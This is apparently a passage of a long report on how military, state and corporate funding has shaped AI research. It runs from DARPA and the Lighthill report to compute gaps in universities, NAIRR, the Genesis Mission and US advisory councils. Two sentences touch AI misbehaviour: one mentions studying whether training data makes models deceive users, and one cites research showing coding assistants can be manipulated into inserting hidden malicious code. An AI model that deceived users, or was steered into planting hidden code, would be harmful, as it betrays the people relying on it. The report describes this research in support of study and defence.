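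This is close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community whose members take official posts. The academics had more freedom than the physicists of the Manhattan Project, probably because the military did not need a thinking machine by a particular date. But only a few academics had this freedom. Researchers elsewhere had little chance of building a rival laboratory because computers were so expensive, and critics of the system argued that it underfunded ideas that the favoured centres did not share.

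### Relevance and deadlines

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent use for a specific military function. Senator Mike Mansfield thought the Vietnam War had shown that the department was out of control, and he wanted civilian agencies to fund basic science. Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

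At first, much of the change was in the paperwork. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of the office in 1969, recalled that its submissions to Congress stressed the possible impact of AI and left out the theory. Funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, according to the National Research Council, but researchers had to provide more interim reports and tangible results.

The pressure increased under George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He asked every applicant six questions, including how they would measure success and what "mid-term exams" they would set. By his own account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions, and he replied that this was irresponsible. The share of the office's budget spent on basic research fell from about 60 per cent in the early 1970s to 42 per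 cent by 1980.

Some of the questions made little sense for basic research. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes how officials admired the ideas in a Stanford proposal but had it completely restructured to include milestones. Les Earnest, who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." Even Licklider, a former director of the office with a strong reputation, could no longer protect the old way of working. He returned to run the office in 1974 but could not get a new programme on management information approved, and he left the following year after clashing with Heilmeier.

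The Speech Understanding Research programme of 1971–76 showed how much depends on who defines success. Roberts started it against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An advisory group that included Newell and Licklider instead proposed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people about a restricted subject. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to fund another five if the work went well.

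Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. The engineering company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated another system, but nobody tested the one that the Stanford Research Institute built with the System Development Corporation. The researchers and ARPA had not agreed at the start exactly how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the planned second phase. Roland and Shiman say only that speech research missed its benchmarks. The National Research Council's account seems fairer, since a target without an agreed test lets the sponsor decide afterwards whether the researchers have met it.

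DARPA learned from the dispute, and when it returned to large-scale speech recognition research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on evaluation methods in advance. The earlier work had been more useful than the cancellation suggested. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students who joined Carnegie Mellon during the programme, used statistics on which words follow each other instead of relying mainly on grammar rules. Their company, Dragon Systems, released a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997.

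### The Lighthill report in Britain

British AI researchers lost support at about the same time, although their main funder was a civilian body, the Science Research Council. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an independent report to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. In his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. He finished it in July 1972, and the council published it in 1973.

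Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as in factories, and of using computers to study the brain and nervous system. He saw much less value in the third part, which was supposed to connect the other two and included building general-purpose robots. One of his technical objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at each step must consider a hundred sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a faster computer soon stops helping unless the program has a way to rule out options. Lighthill thought this problem had already caused programs that prove mathematical theorems to fall short of hopes.

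Donald Michie, who led much of the AI work at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and had consulted too few specialists. John McCarthy, one of the field's American founders, noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill cited many authors but no specific papers. A group of eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and another wrote in June. None of this seems to have changed the council's mind.

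Although Lighthill was an outsider, some experts agreed with him. He listed about 50 people he had consulted, including Michie and McCarthy. The council published replies alongside his report, including one from the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who basically agreed with him. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, said his only disagreement was that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. The council could therefore find academic support for either side, much as Truman could over the hydrogen bomb.

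The council may also have known what conclusion it wanted. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer, and *Brain boxes* (Royal Society, 2025) adds that the council was already worried about costs. Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he probably did not need much persuading. By Dür's test, Lighthill had less influence than his fame suggests, because a council with these worries might well have cut AI anyway. His report at least made the cuts easier to defend. In 1982 Needham and a colleague recommended significantly upgrading AI staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

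The report also had an effect in the United States. The Defense Department set up its own panel to review DARPA's AI work. The panel included leading AI researchers, but it raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money away from robotics. The Stanford Research Institute suffered most because it had committed heavily to robots such as Shakey, which could plan its own movements.

### Strategic Computing

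The military returned to AI with much more money in 1983. Over the next ten years, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion in addition to the agency's existing spending on computer research. The programme was meant to achieve machine intelligence by advancing microchips, computer design and AI software together. Japan had announced a national programme for intelligent computers in 1981, and President Reagan was expanding the defence budget, so it was a good time to ask Congress for money.

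The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran Licklider's old office, IPTO, and had helped create the Arpanet, the military-funded computer network that preceded the internet. His first proposal, in September 1982, would have funded promising research in three fields and left most military applications for later. He expected only one or two applications to become practical within six years. University researchers liked this approach. Newell later said of the office's directors that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves."

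DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, an engineer who had run a NASA space centre, agreed that the research was worthwhile but did not think he could persuade Congress to fund it without concrete products. He also wanted deadlines. Kahn answered that this was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set off. But in May 1983 he produced a second draft with three applications: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and a robot submarine.

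That September, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper asked a new colleague, the computer scientist Lynn Conway, to rewrite the plan. Her team worked away from DARPA's headquarters and strengthened the military applications. By the final version of October 1983 a land vehicle had replaced the submarine, which gave each armed service a project of its own:

| Application | Service | AI research it was meant to drive | What the plan called for |
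|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Computer vision | Travel 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h and report on a target |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Speech recognition | Help a pilot in real time, with some monitoring perhaps 100 times faster than before |
| Battle management | Navy | Natural language | Suggest and simulate attacks using a system of about 20,000 rules |

All three also needed expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying large numbers of if-then rules. The land vehicle needed about 6,500 rules running at 7,000 a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second. Academics helped set these targets when Kahn asked specialists around the country, most of whom DARPA already funded, to predict what their fields could achieve in five or ten years. But they were now answering Cooper's questions. Kahn's first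 draft had listed sixteen areas of AI, and the final plan concentrated on the four that the applications needed.

Kahn insisted that the final plan carry no author's name, partly because it embarrassed him. In his version, better chips would lead to better computers, then to better AI and eventually to applications nobody had thought of. In the final plan, the applications set the requirements for AI, and AI set the requirements for the computers and chips. Roland and Shiman point out that engineers therefore had to start designing the vehicle before the research it depended on had been done. They could use existing technology, which made the research unnecessary, or wait for breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

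Strategic Computing gave companies a larger share of its money than earlier AI programmes had. About 60 per cent of its funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. Kahn's second draft had set aside only 25 to 30 per cent for universities. But academics did not necessarily have less money. The National Research Council reports that federal spending on basic AI research rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, while spending on applied AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from about $62 million to $188 million. Basic research grew but became a smaller part of a field increasingly focused on building military products.

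The programme did not produce machine intelligence. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones of the major projects, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into a larger system. A small industry selling expensive computers designed for AI grew up around the programme, then collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. DARPA gradually shifted its attention to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction. The lasting gains were less dramatic, and Kahn could reasonably have said he had expected this. Speech recognition improved steadily, and developers used techniques from expert systems in ordinary commercial software.

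### Objections from computer scientists

Most computer scientists who were offered Strategic Computing money seem to have been happy to take it. The main organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an electronic discussion group started at a Xerox laboratory in 1981. One of its leading figures, Severo Ornstein, had worked with Kahn on the winning technical proposal for the Arpanet, so the critics knew the military funding system well.

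They objected first that the three applications turned all the research into weapons research. Someone who designed a chip or studied language would, in their view, be helping to build "killer robots". Google employees raised the same worry in 2018 when they protested against Project Maven. The earlier critics also thought it wrong to give machines decisions about life and death. The land vehicle was officially for reconnaissance, but they expected the Army to put a gun on it, and they asked how it would recognise civilians. Finally, they thought AI was too unreliable for such uses. Ornstein said the field had been full of "false promises and hype", and he and AI researcher Terry Winograd warned against computers that controlled nuclear weapons.

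These objections did little to slow the programme and may even have helped it. Roland and Shiman found that the group's opposition improved the programme's reputation in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of the machines the critics feared. The critics' concerns got more attention in Congress, where Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed Cooper at a hearing on whether a computer might have to start a missile defence before anyone could reach the president. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, although he privately doubted that the missile defence programme would work.

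That programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. It was separate from Strategic Computing, but it also depended on software. In 1985 the office in charge appointed a panel to advise on computing for battle management. One member was David Parnas, a software engineering professor at the University of Victoria in Canada who had long advised the US Navy. He resigned in June and explained why in a series of short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

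Parnas, who did not object to military work in general, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the missile defence software. A bridge that can carry ten tons will almost certainly carry nine, but a program can work for one input and fail completely for a nearly identical one, so engineers cannot rely on a safety margin. Large programs become dependable only after people use them and fix the faults they find. This software would face its first realistic test in a nuclear war, against an enemy trying to behave unexpectedly, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. He concluded that neither AI nor automatic programming nor mathematical proofs that programs are correct would solve the problem.

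The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, replied in its report that December. It agreed that software was the hardest part and criticised the contractors for designing the weapons before the software. But it thought the task was feasible if the system consisted of many battle stations that worked largely independently. Engineers could then test one station and reason about the rest, and a fault in one would not disable the others. Parnas replied that the stations would still need to share information about their targets and that the same mistake could make them fail together.

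Parnas had the better argument on testing. Dividing the system reduces the damage from some faults, but it does not show how the whole system would perform in an attack nobody has seen. But the panel was right that a defence might be useful without being perfect, and how useful it had to be was a political question. Parnas helped make software central to the public debate, but the research continued. The United States never built a layered missile defence of the kind Reagan described, though its cost and the end of the Cold War may explain that as well as any software problem does.

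### How far did sponsors shape the questions?

Historians disagree about how much military funding changed AI as a science. The National Research Council emphasises the freedom of the early years, when ARPA's funding categories were so broad that researchers could treat their work as almost unconnected to any application. Roland and Shiman likewise describe officials who pursued computers because they thought computers were good for the country, and assumed the military would benefit too. By contrast, Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that the Cold War military influenced computing more deeply. In his account, researchers and officers influenced each other, and scientists came to share the military's interest in command, control and automatic systems without being ordered to.

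The evidence that early AI researchers had freedom comes largely from people who benefited from it. The National Research Council relied heavily on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, and Newell was unlikely to say that the Pentagon had chosen his ideas. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, fought with them over control of the findings and later withdrew its funding, so they are unlikely to have written what the agency wanted.

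Edwards's claim is harder to test, because nobody knows what AI researchers would have studied with another sponsor. A few cases suggest that many of the questions would have been similar. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers already wanted to simulate every aspect of intelligence. NASA gave an early grant for DENDRAL, a pioneering expert system that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and DARPA funded it later. In Britain, a civilian council demanded practical results at least as firmly as the Pentagon did, which suggests that this demand did not depend on military money.

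The sponsors' influence is much easier to see in which of these questions they funded and for how long. Robotics lost support in the 1970s, and speech recognition nearly disappeared from DARPA's budget before returning in 1984. Vision became a priority in 1983 partly because the Army's vehicle needed to see the road. Even the fairer speech tests that DARPA introduced steered research, because every laboratory quickly adopted whichever method scored best. This produced better products sooner but, according to some critics, left fewer people trying other methods.

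## Can universities still work at the frontier, and do state programmes help them?

Companies may have reduced academics' say over AI by outspending them, before any government took charge. The timing supports this explanation, since industry pulled ahead of academia in hiring new AI PhDs before China published its national AI plan in 2017. In the United States and Canada, industry hired 76 new AI PhDs in 2010 and academia hired 72. By 2016 the figures were 134 and 63, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The shift was well under way by 2023, when Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson described industry's growing dominance of AI research in the journal *Science*.

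### Models, chips and people

Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI identified for 2025. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. Epoch chooses these models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or many citations, so its list leaves out most small academic systems, but it is a fair guide to who builds the most capable models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) points out that Epoch found no notable models from academia alone for 2024.

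Universities are short of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could simultaneously use about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. About 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined power of about 17 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that total had more than tripled every year since 2022.

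Most new AI PhD graduates still join companies, but a growing share enter academia. Between 2022 and 2024, the number entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share fell from 77 to about 65 per cent. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That seems right for new graduates, but the figures do not cover established professors who leave. New lecturers also still lack the computing power to train a frontier model if they have only four GPUs.

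### One training run and one grant

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour). A typical university grant is far smaller. The Department of Energy's award for early-career scientists, which we use as an example, gives a university researcher about $875,000 over five years, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026).

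Training Grok 4 cost as much as 560 of these grants, and the department has made only 797 such awards to university researchers since the scheme began in 2010. A researcher who spent the whole grant on chip time, at the roughly $2 an hour implied by Epoch's figures, could buy about 440,000 H100-hours but would have nothing left to pay students. Those hours amount to less than a fifth of one per cent of the Grok 4 training run. A researcher running four H100s continuously would need about 7,000 years to match the full run.

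Epoch's estimate relies on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from its previous model, but even if the true cost were half as much, no ordinary grant would come close to covering it. The final training run is also only a small part of the expense. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about 10 per cent of it on the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for things like experiments and synthetic data. Costs have kept rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that presumably went on serving customers.

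If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a latecomer who already knows can build a similar model for much less. A well-funded group of universities might therefore be able to stay some way behind the companies, but the companies would then choose the direction of the work.

### Which questions need a frontier model?

Lack of compute most harms research on how frontier models are made. For example, a researcher might think that removing certain texts from the training data would make a model less likely to deceive its users. Testing this at full scale requires training one large model with the texts and another without them. Experiments on small models can suggest an answer, but the effect may disappear or reverse in a larger one. Only a few companies can afford the full test, and they may not publish the result. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable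 models, so outsiders often cannot check how a company trained its system or try a different method.

Academics can study many other questions with only access to a finished model. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, found a real risk that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code while the output looked normal.

Anyone who can send a model questions can test how it behaves, but studying its internal workings usually requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an interface that let users send queries but didn't give them the weights. Academics who want to study the internals of the most capable systems therefore depend on what companies choose to release, however many GPUs their universities buy.

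Some research needs neither kind of model. A mathematician can work on why learning algorithms succeed, and an economist can study how AI affects wages. Researchers at Cornell University built a simulated environment called KnotGym, in which AI systems try to tie and untie knots. Their systems did well on simple knots and worse on complicated ones, a useful finding about spatial reasoning that did not require a frontier training run.

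Academics also publish plenty of work on large models with modest equipment. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many purposes, used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. More computing power was associated with more papers and citations, especially in industry, but some papers from institutions with little compute were highly cited. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on papers from leading language technology conferences.

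These studies offer reassuring evidence about academic careers but less evidence about academic influence. A sample of accepted papers cannot include projects that researchers never started because they lacked chips. Citations measure influence on other researchers, but a company can ignore a much-cited paper when it decides what to build.

The non-profit institute Ai2 has shown that selecting better training data can make up for some of the missing compute. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters, or adjustable numbers, than Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI calls the two models comparable on several benchmarks. This is somewhat generous, since its own chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78 per cent on a mathematics exam and four company models scoring more than 91. Still, outsiders can study how Ai2 built its model, which they cannot do with most of the better ones.

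### What the National AI Research Resource has supplied

The American government's most direct response to the shortage is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private companies. Much of what it distributes is donated. According to the NSF, Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud computing credits, and the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million hours of computing on H100 chips. Voltage Park's contribution would cover about 0.4 per cent of the computing used to train Grok 4, and researchers across the country had to share it.

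NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026. The Louisiana and Cornell projects were among those supported. Other projects used its computers to identify crop pests from photographs and to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric is using NAIRR to help researchers see what happens inside large language models. None of these projects trained a frontier model, but the work on security and on models' internals could help outsiders judge the companies' systems.

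The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. In September the foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the University of Texas at Austin. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had by then connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources. The award, which averages $7 million a year, pays for coordination, training and a shared website, so the amount of compute will still depend largely on what agencies and companies provide.

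NAIRR gives academics more freedom than most state programmes do. The NSF and its federal partners set the goals and requirements, but the wide range of projects suggests that researchers still choose most of the questions. The new centre must also set up a user forum and collect feedback. NAIRR's main limitation is its size. It can help a department with four GPUs run an experiment that needs forty, but not an experiment that needs a hundred thousand. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also asks whether shared resources will reach researchers at poorer institutions and whether those researchers will know how to use them.

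### Who controls the Genesis Mission?

The Genesis Mission is larger and much more closely directed. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy hopes it will double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025).

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), has the energy secretary run the programme within his department and set its priorities. The president's assistant for science and technology provides general leadership and keeps the work in line with national objectives. Tech Policy Press identifies the two officials as Chris Wright and Michael Kratsios.

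The same two officials control the choice of scientific problems. The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The president's assistant then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. Each year the secretary must update it to reflect scientific progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities. The order does not require either official to consult a university, though scientists inside the agencies and national laboratories may well have shaped the list.

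The secretary also controls access to the programme's computing platform. He must set procedures for vetting users and outside partners, as well as rules on data, cybersecurity, classification and export controls. The groups involved get rather different things from the order:

| Group | What the order offers | First projects led, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Research partnerships, fellowships and training, and vetted access to the platform | 168 |
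| National laboratories | A central role, with their supercomputers supporting the platform and their robotic laboratories under review for it | 87 |
| Companies | Partnerships, prize competitions, and rules on who owns and can sell the resulting inventions | 19 |

Four non-profit organisations lead the remaining projects. The order's working provisions treat academics mostly as partners, trainees and suppliers of data, and give them no seat in its management. The order also provides no money, and everything in it depends on what Congress appropriates.

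### The money and the results so far

In December 2025 the Department of Energy put $320 million into early work on the Genesis Mission and signed memorandums of understanding with 24 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Research teams could apply for a further $293 million from March 2026. They had to address at least one of the 26 challenges the government had by then chosen, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams could win more for three years. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend $293 million on compute and infrastructure in about three days.

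The department announced the first 278 projects on 22 July. Universities lead 60 per cent of them, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, but companies outnumber universities by 157 to 142 among the 342 participating institutions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US DOE's Genesis Mission sees largest response in department history*. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, aims to speed up the construction of nuclear facilities and reduce their running costs.

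In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports. Universities lead seven, national laboratories four and a fusion company one. The department had allocated $250 million by July, so the total exceeds the original $293 million. The department either found extra money or counted the awards differently.

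The programme has few scientific results to show yet. Small teams that started in July will not finish their nine months until spring 2027. The department's science chief, Darío Gil, said that the October winners had "already demonstrated what is possible", but he was announcing his own programme's awards. At least part of the platform exists. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a video shown at the July summit, which disappointed some of the audience because it was pre-recorded. Users will be able to choose among frontier models through a single gateway and combine them with the laboratories' data and simulations.

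This new money arrived while the administration was trying to shrink the NSF, which runs NAIRR and is a main funder of academic computer science. The administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the foundation from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, a reduction about seventeen times the size of the $293 million Genesis call. Congress rejected most of that cut, but the foundation had already cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025, so a university could win a Genesis award and still have reason to fear for its research budget.

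Restrictions on foreign students may do more lasting harm to universities. More than half of the people who earned AI-related doctorates in the United States in 2024 were not US residents, and Stanford HAI expects their numbers to fall because the government has revoked visas and discouraged applicants. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 per cent in the most recent year measured. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced a Genesis fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, with planned funding of up to $100 million. But the fellowship is open only to domestic students, and its funding after the 2027 fiscal year depends on Congress.

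### Partners or users?

The best argument for these programmes is that they let academics do research they could not otherwise afford. A physicist who could never train a frontier model can now use several of them, along with some of the world's fastest computers. Mariel Pettee, who leads a Genesis project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is studying how large AI models can learn from data across different areas of physics. She described the award as support for "curiosity-driven fundamental research", according to UW–Madison (2026). Her project may improve our understanding of AI as well as physics. If enough academics gain this kind of experience, governments will have more people outside AI companies who understand the technology.

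The opposing argument is that academics are becoming well-equipped users of systems that other people direct. Officials choose the challenges, companies supply the frontier models, and professors work out how to apply the models to the challenges. Gil said people fail to appreciate that Genesis is "AI for something — for science, for engineering". That is a reasonable aim for an energy department, but it leaves the design of general-purpose AI to the companies. DARPA expected the military applications in its Strategic Computing programme to drive new AI research, whereas many Genesis projects can succeed with existing models.

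Disputes that don't involve academics can also affect which tools they use. Anthropic was among the first Genesis partners, but it quarrelled with the Defense Department, and by March 2026 the programme's website no longer listed it. By then the Department of Energy was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic's technology. A university team that had built its methods around Anthropic's models might have had to start again.

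We cannot tell from the record number of applications which case is right. Professors may have applied because they liked the 26 challenges, or because they needed money and other grants looked uncertain. To apply Dür's test, we would have to know which problems they would have studied with the same funds and no list. Pettee seems to have got support for something she already wanted to do. Others may have taken a nine-month award tied to an official challenge in place of a longer project of their own.

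The case that academics are becoming users is stronger for Genesis than for NAIRR. Genesis gives university scientists considerable influence over how research is done, since they propose the methods and lead most of the teams, but little formal say over its goals. NAIRR offers each researcher less but lets them choose more of the questions, including awkward ones about whether companies' products are safe. Neither programme gives academics enough compute to build models that rival the companies' best.

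Company spending therefore explains most of the decline in academics' role as builders of AI, and it began before governments treated the technology as a strategic priority. But it does not explain why officials rather than scientists choose the Genesis challenges. The government could have paid for the same computers and let panels of researchers decide how to use them, much as ARPA let its favoured laboratories choose their problems in the 1960s.

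## Who advises the United States government on AI?

Michael Kratsios, one of the two officials who choose the Genesis Mission's scientific problems, also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outsiders who advise the president. Only one of the first 13 members President Trump named in March 2026 worked at a university, compared with about two-thirds of members under President Biden. But in 2020 a commission with only a handful of academics helped win universities the shared computing programme that became NAIRR.

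### Five bodies since 2018

| Body | Founded | Members | Academics | Company leaders | Powers | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | August 2018, closed 2021 | 15 | 2 at universities, 3 at research institutes | 5 from large technology companies | Advised Congress and the president | Several recommendations became law |
| Biden's PCAST | January 2021 | 30 | About 21 | Up to 9, including some officials | Advised the president | Backed NAIRR, which had already started |
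| Homeland Security AI board | April 2024 | 22 | 1 | 13 chief executives | Advised the homeland security secretary | A voluntary framework for infrastructure |
| Trump's second PCAST | January 2025, first members March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 12, including investors | Advises the president | None known by December 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Senior officials | None among its named officials | None among its named officials | Coordinates agencies that its members run | Report due about 12 February 2027 |

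The first four could only give advice, which officials were free to ignore. The Super Intelligence Force also writes recommendations for the president, but its leaders can act on many of them without waiting for him, because they run intelligence, consumer protection and military research.

Only Biden's PCAST had an academic majority, and it was also the only one of the five bodies without a mainly security or competitive purpose. Biden's officials also set up the Homeland Security board, to protect things like power grids and transport from AI-related threats. They filled most of it with chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only academic. The difference in membership is therefore not just a difference between presidents, since Biden seems to have consulted professors about science and companies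 about security. Five bodies are too few to prove a rule, but this is what we would expect if governments want specialists more and academics less once they see a technology as a security matter.

### How one recommendation became law

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in its annual defence act of 2018 and asked it what the country should do to meet its security needs in AI. Congress had therefore already chosen the goal and wanted advice on how to reach it. Senior members of six congressional committees picked 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries picked the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior scientists from Google and Microsoft. The two members from universities were José-Marie Griffiths,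 the president of Dakota State University, and Jason Matheny, who ran a centre on technology and security at Georgetown.

In March 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a task force and a pilot programme for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress set up only the task force, through the National AI Initiative Act, and gave universities four of its twelve seats. The act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the next defence act. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Biden ordered a pilot that October, and the National Science Foundation opened it three months later. The resource has never had a budget close to what the task force requested.

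Researchers might have got the pilot without the commission. Li and her Stanford colleague John Etchemendy were already campaigning for a national research cloud in the spring of 2020, other leading universities supported them, and members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill for a task force that June. The commission added a security argument to the universities' case. Putting the proposal in a defence bill also helped, because Congress passes one every year and a separate science bill might have waited much longer. By Dür's test, this looks like partial influence, more over timing than over the idea.

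The commission had less success when it asked for a large increase in research funding. Its final report of March 2021 urged the government to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The entire NSF budget is still only about $9 billion.

Biden's PCAST had many more academics, but it is harder to find anything it changed in AI policy. Its main report on AI, which the council considered in April 2024 according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), was about using AI in scientific research. The report supported NAIRR, but the pilot had already opened in January. However, GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* says that members discussed AI in research with Biden in September 2023, a month before he ordered the pilot, so they may have helped to persuade him then.

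### Counting professors

People often compare Biden's PCAST with Trump's using a different measure for each. R&D World reports that 20 of Biden's 30 members belonged to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, and that John Martinis is the only academic on Trump's council. The academies elect people for distinguished work, so a member may be a company engineer, and many good professors are not members.

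Scientific American counts members by their jobs instead. Under Biden, 19 of the 28 ordinary members were academic researchers. Two of the council's co-chairs, Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology and Maria Zuber of MIT, also worked at universities, which brings the total to about 21 of 30, or 70 per cent. The figure for the 2026 council is one in 13, or 8 per cent.

The share of council members who belong to the national academies fell less than the share who hold academic jobs. Sergey Brin of Google, Huang, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, all belong to the engineering academy, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). That makes at least three of the 13 members, or 23 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under Biden. Both drops are large, but the one in academic employment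 is more relevant to whether people outside companies have a say.

Martinis is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on quantum effects in electrical circuits. The council therefore has no academic AI researcher at all. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists the other members:

- Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Huang, Su, Brin and Michael Dell, all from large technology companies
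- Catz and Larry Ellison, both of Oracle
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist
- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear fission and fusion companies
- David Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam, who founded companies in agricultural technology and cryptocurrency

This is also a change from Trump's first term, when about half the members were academics. Taylor counts eight of the 15 people who served, and Scientific American counts seven of 13, excluding the chair. But that council started in much the same way. In 2019, McKenzie reported that six of its seven new appointees worked for companies and that the White House said several more academics would follow.

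The 2026 council can have up to 24 members, so its makeup could still change. If Trump gave all 11 remaining seats to professors, professors would make up half the council. The White House promised more appointments "in the near future" but does not appear to have announced any by early December. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports about his private life and possible foreign intelligence interest in him, and it is unclear whether he will stay on the council.

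### Why company leaders?

The administration's stated reasons are national security and a belief in business. In his order re-establishing PCAST, Trump called American technological dominance "a national security imperative", according to Fortune (2026). NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council* quotes an official argument for "empowering entrepreneurs" and private-sector creativity, though the same sentence includes a promise to reinvigorate research institutions. David Sacks, the council's other co-chair, said its recommendations should ensure America "leads—and wins" in AI.

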